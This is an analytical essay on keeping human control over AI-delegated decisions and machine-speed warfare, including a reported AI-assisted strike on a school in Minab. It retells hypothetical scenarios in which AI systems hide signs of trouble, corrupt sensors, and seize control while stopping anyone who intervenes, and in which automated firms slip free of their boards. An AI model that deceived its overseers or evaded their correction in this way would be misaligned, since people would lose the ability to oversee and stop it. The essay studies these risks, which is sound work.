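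But Alice's delegate can respond to some surprising tactics, such as a new way of hiding drones or breaking into computers, without learning anything more about what she values. The reader's argument depends on tactics that the delegate can't handle through competence alone and that raise questions Alice has left open. Bob has a reason to look for such tactics, but nobody knows how common they are.

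New technology adds choices even when nobody is trying to surprise anyone. Christiano expects technology to approach maturity within 50 to 100 years, and potentially much sooner, after which new inventions would eventually become rarer. Until then, he wants people to be "isolated from the incomprehensible" and to make some changes slowly and carefully. The years before maturity are therefore the hardest for his plan, because rivals would be fighting with new inventions while people were still trying to take their time.

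The reader's analogy to disinformation campaigns only partly supports this case. Those campaigns did raise questions that democracies had not settled. People who agree that foreign propaganda is harmful still disagree about how far a government should restrict speech to stop it. Yet they have argued about this for years and kept the power to decide. The analogy makes it plausible that conflict forces unsettled questions on people, but it provides little evidence about whether they would be overwhelmed "pretty quickly", as the reader predicted.

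Limits could also settle some of these questions before they become urgent. If the island already had a law against buying votes, Alice would not have to work out what she thought of Bob's offer by six o'clock, because her delegate could enforce the law. A law written in advance will miss some new tactics, though, and Bob's delegate would presumably look for them.

### Losing control without a rebellion

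Christiano's 2021 story reaches a similar outcome by a different route. AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people can no longer follow, so people judge them by results, checking whether their bank balances grow and whether their cities survive in war games. At first, people discover the failures and correct them. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because they could corrupt the communications from it and make everything look fine. People respond by adding more cameras, satellites and auditors.

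Eventually machines build the sensors too, and people cannot tell real warnings from bogus ones. People could still shut the machines down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Most people are healthier and happier than before, so the harm is hard to see. In the end, the machines seize or destroy the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The systems in the story are not intent-aligned, because training has taught them to prevent reports of trouble, when people want to prevent the trouble itself. A loyal delegate would presumably warn Alice that her sensors had become unreliable, so the story does not show that obedient systems would overwhelm her. But it illustrates how operators could stop understanding a conflict long before they lost the formal power to end it. Christiano expected a better outcome than the story's, which assumes both a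 harder alignment problem and a more competent society than he thought likely.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "multipolar failure", in which many interacting AI systems cause a disaster that no single system planned. In one of his stories, companies automate their management and trade with one another in a "production web" that no longer needs people. At first, each company's board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the company's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first, even if its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

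By the time people are sure that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are too well defended and too entangled with basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need.

Christiano could not see at what point an aligned company would turn against its shareholders. He asked why a loyal chief executive would not explain the danger to the board, since the outcome would be catastrophic for the machines as well. If food and oxygen were running out, loyal systems should work hard to secure them. He also thought a company could preserve human values while losing very little competitiveness. The scenario seemed to him to depend on systems that were not aligned.

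Critch replied that the board would already have ordered the system to move too fast for such conversations. He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He argued that a value very close to one is not the same as one, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. By this reasoning, tiny departures from the board's wishes could add up over a million decisions. This assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them. Regular meetings would correct some of them, so the danger is greatest where boards have stopped holding meetings.

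A delegate's ability to explain things to its operator is a good defence only if the operator still makes time to listen. If Alice tells her delegate to stop reporting because Bob's delegate acts without delay, the conflict could move too fast for her to follow, even though her delegate did exactly as she asked.

Critch thought the solution was for rivals to strike a bargain, but he expected them to fail without significant progress on bargaining between AI systems. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, was more hopeful. She argued that aligned systems could take over designing cooperative ones. Each would have an incentive to make itself more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

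In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from companies to society. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending, for example, makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to workers' pay. If AI systems replace workers, people lose their wages and their power to strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say.

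These losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profited from replacing people could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the replacement harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This process is slower than a war, but it could affect what happens after one. Alice might find that the institutions around her could now work without her and had little reason to give back the decisions she had delegated.

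*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI that made better decisions could increase their effective control over events. Its guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

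Other critics expect leaders' self-interest to protect them. Leaders would avoid arrangements that took away their power, and reasonably honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Defenders of the paper answer that competition may favour leaders who feel powerful while they hand over more and more decisions. One author also pointed out that organisations, rather than individuals, deploy most AI systems. Systems that loyally serve an organisation could still work against the people in it.

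If the critics are right about self-interest, Alice might keep control while the other islanders lost theirs, perhaps to her. That could be terrible for them, but it would contradict the claim that the conflict sweeps up the people in charge. The critics also ask whether people could deal with the problems as they emerge. People might manage that with changes to jobs and taxes that take years, but Alice had six hours in the dispute over the island's votes.

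## Two military views of war at machine speed

The crew of a warship under missile attack may have only seconds to decide, whereas Alice had six hours. Military writers have argued for at least a decade about how such speeds would affect command. Some expect people to lose control of the fighting. Others expect command to survive, because commanders can settle the important questions beforehand, because war as a whole will stay slow, or because AI will give leaders more time to think.

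### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre has made the best-known case that people could lose control of a war fought at machine speed. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre began with ordinary accidents. The damage a faulty system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long the fault goes uncorrected. A human in the loop can keep the system from repeating a mistake, whereas an unsupervised weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

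Copies of the same software can also make the same error at the same time. Suppose Alice's drones mistake fishing boats for attackers. If each drone can fire every ten seconds and she needs five minutes to understand the problem and stop it, one drone could fire 30 times in that period, and a hundred could fire 3,000 times.

Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. Scharre points out that even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce hundreds of mistakes in a campaign with millions of encounters between weapons and friendly forces. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Scharre credits their crews with regaining control before the errors could become much worse.

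War also adds an opponent. Everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, but an enemy will try to hack a weapon, send it false data or exploit its predictable behavior. Neither side will share its software, so nobody can test how the two sides' systems behave together. Alice's drones might pass every trial and still react to Bob's in a way that neither Alice nor Bob foresaw. Scharre's main example is the stock market crash of May 2010, which automated trading programs at least made worse.

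Rivals may accept these dangers because being slow is dangerous too. In a talk on his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explained that so many missiles can arrive that a crew could not approve every shot. At least 30 countries therefore have defences with fully automatic modes. As he describes it, one side's autonomous weapons lead the other to automate too. Jamming adds to the pressure to automate, since a drone that loses contact with its operator has to return home, follow earlier orders or act autonomously.

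Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Scharre repeated the question in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

The last part of the argument is that nobody could stop the fighting, because battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. "Flash crashes are bad enough; a flash war would be downright disastrous," Scharre wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Seven years later he asked 80,000 Hours, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" and said there were no good answers.

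The difficulty is partly political. If Alice's drones sink Bob's ferry by mistake, he can't tell whether she meant it, and his supporters may demand revenge before she has found out what happened. If she halts her drones, she has to trust that his will halt too. Human soldiers' need for rest also creates lulls in the fighting, but AI systems don't need rest, as Scharre told Rai Sur in *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*.

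Scharre has real examples for most parts of this argument but none for the whole. He acknowledges that there are no real historical cases of accidental war, though there are many of miscalculation. He guesses that physical combat will take 30 or 40 years to approach speeds at which people can no longer manage tactics, mainly because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. He expects cyber conflict to reach that point much sooner.

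### The brakes on earlier crises

Accidental wars may be absent from the record because crises used to move slowly enough for people to stop them. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, develop this idea while asking whether smaller wars could draw great powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of proxy wars, and none of these became a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues credit four brakes:

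- Leaders usually had hours to decide, where automated systems might leave seconds.
- There was slack between patrons and their proxies, so a patron could avoid treating every clash as its own.
- Washington and Moscow had channels for talking to each other, which they had developed over decades of crises.
- Each side recognised the other's nuclear red lines.

AI could weaken several of these at once. An autonomous system in a proxy war might misidentify a target and attack a great power's forces. Shared AI surveillance could involve patrons more deeply in their proxies' operations. Fabricated images or messages could make it harder for leaders to believe what the other side tells them.

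Kempkey and colleagues express the risk as a product of four quantities: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often nobody manages to relieve that pressure. A small change in the last quantity can greatly change the risk. As an invented example, suppose 100 proxy wars reach a dangerous point. If diplomats defuse 99 of them, one becomes a great-power war. If they defuse 98, their success rate is only one percentage point lower, but the number of great-power wars doubles.

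The Cold War record fits this account, but it is also consistent with the danger never having been very high. Kempkey and colleagues dispute the second reading by citing 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. This is good evidence that people used the time they had, but it doesn't show which of the four brakes mattered most, so it also doesn't show how much safety would be lost if people no longer had hours to decide.

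Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts involving AI will raise the chance of great-power war. They are more confident that the chance will rise than about how much, and the increase may be small. They think pressure to escalate becomes "likely" to rise once AI systems outpace diplomacy. But they note that great powers use proxies partly to avoid fighting each other, and that AI could improve early warning and crisis management.

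### Control through intent set beforehand

Other writers accept the speed and move human control to an earlier point. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, described "hyperwar" in a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In a hyperwar, people give broad instructions but make almost none of the decisions in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Machines plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it.

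Allen and Husain tell two stories about an attack on an American destroyer. In one, set in 2018, a cyberattack blinds the ship and locks its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons cripples it within minutes while the sailors struggle to react, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship.

In the other, set in 2027, an AI system defeats the cyberattack within microseconds, predicts that a physical attack will follow and warns the fleet. The captain already has wide authority to engage attackers. He launches a swarm of defensive drones with one gesture, and they then fight without him. The ship is badly damaged but survives. Afterwards he realises that almost every step that required a human had put the ship at risk.

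Allen and Husain argue that people tire, can attend to only a few things at once and think too slowly for such a battle. Software has none of these limits, and what one machine learns can be copied to all the others.

The military historian James Lacey goes further in *Humanity's Last Order* (2026). He predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of future wars, and that any country that insists on keeping humans in or even on the loop will lose. He concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever. Their influence would come through commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and the result that should end it. Once the fighting started, they would have little chance to correct a poorly conceived order.

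This can reasonably be called command. No general directs 10,000 soldiers individually. Officers explain the purpose and limits of an operation, and their subordinates work out the rest, sometimes while out of contact. If Alice orders her drones to defend the harbour but never to fire on the town, they could fight a 40-second battle without her and still do what she wanted. Having her approve each shot might weaken the defence without putting it any more under her command. Christiano's instruction to gather "flexible influence" relies on a similar idea, though it covers far more than a battle.

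But the destroyer is a favourable example, because anything flying at the ship is probably a threat and everyone aboard wants to stop it. The story is also fiction, written by two people with a stake in the technology. Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board. Lacey's forecast assumes that AI will match people at every cognitive task, which he expects by 2035 at the latest, and that such systems will remain aligned.

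Intent is harder to convey when the aim is political. Scharre's example is telling troops that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. A human officer can understand that instruction, even if she is unsure what it means in practice. Scharre is not sure an AI system would understand the consequences of its actions in the same way, though he says it might.

Even a system that interprets its own side's intent perfectly may face another system with different orders. Ved Shinde's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, published by the Lowy Institute, recounts a version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis imagined by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, in which American ships automatically fire at any Soviet vessel that crosses the blockade. If Moscow knew this, the choice to start a war would be Moscow's, which might deter it. But although Washington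 would have decided its intent in advance, it could not control whether Moscow thought the threat was a bluff, and a ship might also fire by accident.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) extends this into a story of disaster, in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming red lines into fleets of drones. The automated counterattacks are slightly too strong, so each one crosses another of the other side's red lines. Leaders find the process hard to reverse in practice, and reversing it makes them look weak to their own people. The story is an illustration, not evidence that this would happen. But it shows a gap in the case for prior intent, because each commander can write a sensible order without anyone having considered what the two orders will do together.

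### The case that war stays human-paced

Other writers doubt that wars will speed up as a whole. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the most developed case in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they argue that AI is not a simple substitute for human decision-making. Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, summarises their framework as dividing a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about how to act in line with one's goals and values, and the action.

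Machine learning makes predictions easier to produce. When something becomes easier to get, the things people use with it often become more valuable, as cheap cars make roads more useful. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that easier prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable.

Suppose Alice's system estimates an 80% chance that an approaching boat carries weapons. If she thinks sinking an innocent boat is as bad as letting an armed one land, she should fire whenever the chance is above 50%. If she thinks it is ten times as bad, she should wait until the chance is above about 91%. So at 80%, she should fire in the first case and wait in the second, and she can't use a better sensor to determine which comparison is right.

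Businesses can often get good data and agree on their goals. In war, the enemy hides and deceives, and allies or departments may disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy". A shorter version of the argument, The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, predicts that armed forces relying on AI will become more complex, and that junior staff will have more responsibility for keeping AI systems in line with military objectives.

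VRYAN, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Scharre described to 80,000 Hours, shows how this friction can arise. It was supposed to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack from signs such as the movements of senior leaders and stocks in blood banks. KGB officers had an incentive to submit reports even when they had found nothing useful, so the system received bogus data, which faster computers would not have corrected.

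Physical distance slows war too. Scharre himself says that missiles might take 20 minutes to reach their targets, an exchange of missiles might last up to ten hours, and even a lightning ground invasion would need days or weeks. AI does little to change how fast aircraft fly or how quickly supplies move. He also thinks wars end for political reasons. He and many other analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within 30 days, as it should have on paper, but the war became a contest over which side would bear more suffering for longer. Better targeting can add to that suffering, but leaders and populations still have to decide when they have had enough.

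In 2018, *AI and Autonomy in War*, by the defence research organisation CNA, found that common fears about individual autonomous weapons either assumed technology that did not yet exist or ignored the larger process through which armed forces use them. Planners choose the mission and its limits before a weapon starts searching for a target. The paper judged the military risk from these concerns to be low. Its point about technology is out of date, since armed forces now use far more capable AI, but its point about planning still applies wherever people plan the mission.

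These arguments are strong against the idea that a whole war could begin and end in minutes. They are weaker as evidence that people would stay in control during the fast parts, which may do most of the harm. A ten-hour missile exchange leaves time for a phone call, but perhaps not for a negotiation. Cyberattacks reach their targets almost instantly, and Scharre notes that Russian attacks have disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure within seconds.

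Goldfarb and Lindsay show why armed forces need good human judgement, but an overwhelmed operator may be unable to provide it. A later commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, agrees that AI makes people more important throughout the chain of command, but warns that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur. If a system ranks Alice's options and recommends one, it has already made some of the comparisons she was supposed to make.

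If Alice's judgement becomes more valuable, Bob gains more by misleading her. The subtitle of Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) calls human judgement both an organisational strength and a "strategic liability". Manipulation could therefore overwhelm Alice even in a slow war where she always had time to think.

### AI as a source of extra time

A more hopeful claim is that AI could give leaders more time to decide. Suppose one of Bob's missiles takes 20 minutes to reach the island, and Alice's staff need 15 minutes to check the warning, leaving her five minutes to choose a response. If AI cuts the checking to three minutes, she has 17.

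Scharre thinks there is a legitimate case for this use in nuclear operations, where a launch warning may leave leaders only minutes. AI could also combine several sources of information, so that leaders had less reason to rely on one faulty sensor. He suggests giving a system all the available evidence and asking it to argue that the alarm is false. It might propose checking for a training tape, a research rocket or a malfunction. This bias towards doubt could help people notice an innocent explanation before they made an irreversible choice, though it would be a fault in most other settings.

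AI might also give warning days or weeks earlier. Scharre cites the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American intelligence and satellite images revealed the preparations and the United States shared this with European allies. If AI makes it harder to assemble an army in secret, leaders will more often learn of a planned attack while there is still time to prevent it.

He is much more doubtful about asking AI for the probability of an attack. Developers have no examples of a surprise nuclear attack to train such a system on, and nobody could check whether its estimates were accurate. Better surveillance can also frighten the side being watched. If Bob fears that Alice can find all his missiles, he may build more or feel pressure to launch early in a crisis, and she would lose the time her sensors had gained.

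How people use the time they save matters even more. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* points out that AI can reduce the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but a cycle with a human at the "decide" step still runs at human speed. Suppose a cycle takes an hour, with 50 minutes for gathering and interpreting information and ten for deciding. If AI eliminates the first part, the operator could keep the old pace and deliberate for the full hour, or she could act after ten minutes. If she acts after ten minutes, her thinking takes up the whole cycle, so she could only go faster by thinking less.

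When a missile is incoming, its flight time sets the deadline, and Alice can use all the time AI saves to think. But when she and Bob are racing to strike first, each sets the other's deadline, and any minute she spends thinking gives him another minute to act. Current practice leans towards speed. The US Army wants to get targets from satellite images to its artillery in minutes instead of hours, and American forces in Iran used AI to strike targets at a very high rate. In a speech that Shinde quotes, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told the armed forces to "accelerate like hell".

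### Three questions of fact

Writers on both sides agree that AI will make parts of war much faster, but they disagree on three questions that evidence could help answer.

If people can supervise decisions at this pace, a flash war is unlikely to get far, because someone will notice the first mistakes and intervene. Goldfarb and Lindsay's view also depends on people being able to do this, more than it may seem to, since judgement, however valuable, is of little use to an operator who has no time to exercise it. Lacey, Allen and Husain's view doesn't depend on it, because they have already given up on close supervision during the battle.

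The case for relying on prior intent is weakened most if opposed systems escalate when they meet. If two sets of sensible orders regularly produce a fight that neither commander wanted, better orders on one side won't be enough to prevent it. If opposed systems tend to settle down or hold back, people could miss many individual decisions without losing control of the war.

Whether rivalry forces each side to delegate depends partly on whether speed outweighs quality, as Work's question about faster but worse decisions assumes it can. If it does, Alice may have to remove herself from the loop even though she believes the flash war argument, and she will probably use the time AI saves her to act sooner. She can stop and think if slower, better decisions win or if both sides can keep to a limit.

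## Can people supervise decisions made at machine pace?

Whether operators can keep up with automated decisions depends on how fast the decisions arrive (*a*), how long each takes to review (*t*) and how many people are reviewing (*n*). The reviewers can finish *n* ÷ *t* reviews per unit of time. If decisions arrive faster than that (*a* > *n* ÷ *t*), the backlog grows for as long as the pace lasts.

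### The arithmetic of a backlog

A thousand targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the war in Iran, is about 42 an hour. If each target needs a 30-minute review that day, the arrival rate times the review time (*a* × *t*) is 20.8, so at least 21 people must be reviewing at all times. One person would have 86 seconds per target. Ten people can review 20 targets an hour, so they fall behind by almost 22 an hour and end the day with 520 targets unreviewed. Their commander can slow the strikes, find more reviewers, shorten the reviews or let some targets through unchecked.

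Reviewers also need spare capacity because decisions come in bursts. Under textbook assumptions about random arrivals, if a lone reviewer averages 30 minutes per case and is busy half the time, new cases wait an average of 30 minutes. If she is busy 90% of the time, the average wait rises to four and a half hours. Teams that share a queue do better, but their waits also rise steeply as they approach full capacity.

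Still, keeping 21 reviewers on duty around the clock takes only 63 people working eight-hour shifts, a small number for a large military. The American total of about 13,000 targets in 38 days averages 14 an hour, which eight reviewers at a time could handle if each target took half an hour. Staff can also review many targets before a war starts. At the pace of the Iran campaign, then, a shortage of reviewing time is partly a staffing choice.

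Adding reviewers becomes less practical as the pace rises. A review that takes about 21 people at a time would take about 210 if AI systems proposed ten times as many targets, and about 2,100 if they proposed a hundred times as many. When the work is split, each reviewer sees only her own targets and may not notice the combined effect of the strikes. If one commander has to approve every target personally, extra staff don't give her more time for each one.

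Adding reviewers also doesn't make any single review faster. Suppose Alice has a hundred drones that can each fire every ten seconds, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge a shot. She would need 300 reviewers to keep up, and every shot would still be delayed by at least 30 seconds. If an incoming missile is 20 seconds away, no number of reviewers could judge the shot in time. People can supervise a decision that fast only by setting the rules for it beforehand.

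### How many machines one person can run

The sums change if a machine can work alone between instructions. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed a measure for this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run is the fan-out:

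fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can patrol alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of Alice's time, she can run ten drones. This follows from the backlog rule. Each drone needs her once every ten minutes, so with ten drones she gets one request a minute, and each request takes her a minute. An eleventh drone would make the backlog grow.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real operators manage fewer robots. The engineer Mary Cummings and her colleagues revised the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. Robots wait when the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that they need attention. If Alice's drones wait two minutes on average, her fan-out falls from ten to four.

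An enemy can also make the average misleading. If Bob jams all ten drones at once, they all need Alice in the same minute, and the last one has to wait while she deals with the other nine. The formula also assumes that someone can tell when a robot's performance has become unacceptable. A drone that follows the wrong boat with high confidence looks the same on Alice's screen as one that follows the right boat, so it could keep following the wrong boat long after its neglect time has run out.

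### Why time is not enough

An operator with plenty of time may still approve whatever the machine recommends without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The standard military example is the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq in 2003.

On March 23, 2003, the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

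That training made sense for the war the designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once. But in Iraq the Patriots faced only a handful of missiles, while friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights. With so many aircraft and so few missiles, a large share of a system's warnings will be false even if it rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The crews needed to be more suspicious of the warnings than their training had made them.

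Trusting a machine is often reasonable, which makes the bias hard to remove. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. Only 5 of her roughly 55 rejections are correct. Her colleagues will see that she is wrong about ten times out of eleven when she disagrees with the machine, and she may learn to stop disagreeing, even though her correct rejections could prevent five mistaken attacks.

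Experience with AI changes how people respond to its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how people responded to advice.

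If soldiers behave in the same way, a short course on AI might make them rely on it too much, and only thorough training would help. But the participants were members of the public, without a soldier's training or fear of being hit, and it isn't obvious whether those differences would make soldiers rely on AI more or less.

### The school at Minab

The most important recent case is from the war in Iran, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation of it. Satellite images or official statements support some of the facts, while others come from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters.

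The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in one program, which Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes as condensing hours or days of work into minutes. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets in Iran and helped choose the weapons to use against them. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to Foreign Policy In Focus's *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

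On that first day, February 28, 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and a separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Amnesty International USA gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the American broadcaster KEYT.

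The Minab school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes an Amnesty analysis of satellite images, which found that the school was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off building. So for about ten years, anyone who compared old and new images could have seen that the site had changed.

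There is also strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike. The UN mission found that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and it saw reasonable grounds to treat this as the war crime of attacking a civilian object. A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, as The Yeshiva World reports in *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

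The causes are less certain. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. The fullest summary comes from an openly partisan newsletter, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Its headline claims more than its text, which describes several failures that compounded one another:

- Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.
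- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%. Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten such specialists to one, and none of them reviewed the site.
- Staff used Maven to draw up and vet target lists in minutes, when this had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some of them expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

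According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

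Three of CNN's sources described the failure differently, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that the target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned old records in general and none pointed to Minab. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better software might help staff who never got a warning but would do little for those who were in too much of a hurry to act on one.

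Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources also blamed people. Reviewers who relied on old files were unlikely to suspect a mistake unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

Arguing over whether to blame people or AI obscures how the two interacted. On the reported facts, Maven didn't create the error in the database, but it removed much of the slow work in which someone might have found it. A careful analyst who spends hours preparing a strike examines the target and might discover the error. If software turns the database entry into a recommendation within minutes, the error can reach a commander before anyone has checked.

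More reviewing time alone might not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent 30 minutes reading the same outdated file would probably have approved the strike with greater confidence. She also needed a current image and a reason to look at it. Officials had removed most of the specialists whose job was to provide that reason, and their decision had nothing to do with the speed of AI.

The official response has been slow. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent said a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved many layers. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until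 after the midterm elections to publish the investigation.

A private report may still lead to changes inside the military. But operators elsewhere can't learn from it, and outsiders can't tell how much weight the reviewers gave to AI, stale data or staff cuts.

Congress took up the wider issue on September 16, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not ensure control when AI recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five listed witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing did little to test the military's account.

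Human Rights Watch, one of the organisations that testified, had already called for the speed and scale of military AI systems to stay "within the cognitive capacities of users" in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Under the backlog rule, this means commanders should first work out how long a proper review takes and how many reviewers they have, and only then decide how many targets to approve in a day.

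### Maven's record in Somalia

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less accurate overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, examined Maven's early years. It found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced AI to its targeting, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm.

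The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, so Shabibi examined Somalia. Maven's developers trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country before the system arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that US special forces used. The United States had already carried out raids and drone strikes in Somalia for more than a decade, which allows a comparison of the years before and after Maven's arrival.

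Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because other things also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose over the next two years. Civilian deaths could have increased for that reason alone. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time, so the results may not apply to a campaign with stricter rules.

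Total civilian deaths can also rise while strikes become more accurate. If 20 strikes kill one civilian each, and 60 later strikes kill one civilian for every two strikes, the average number of civilians killed per strike halves, but total deaths rise from 20 to 30. An AI system could cause this by making targets easier to find. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on whether it is judged by the system's accuracy or by the total harm to civilians.

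The finding of no evidence for a reduction is therefore better supported than any claim that Maven caused the rise. It still counts against the claim by officials and companies that AI targeting protects civilians, because the US government has strike-by-strike records that could support that claim and has kept them secret.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in October 2019, when US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and severed the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

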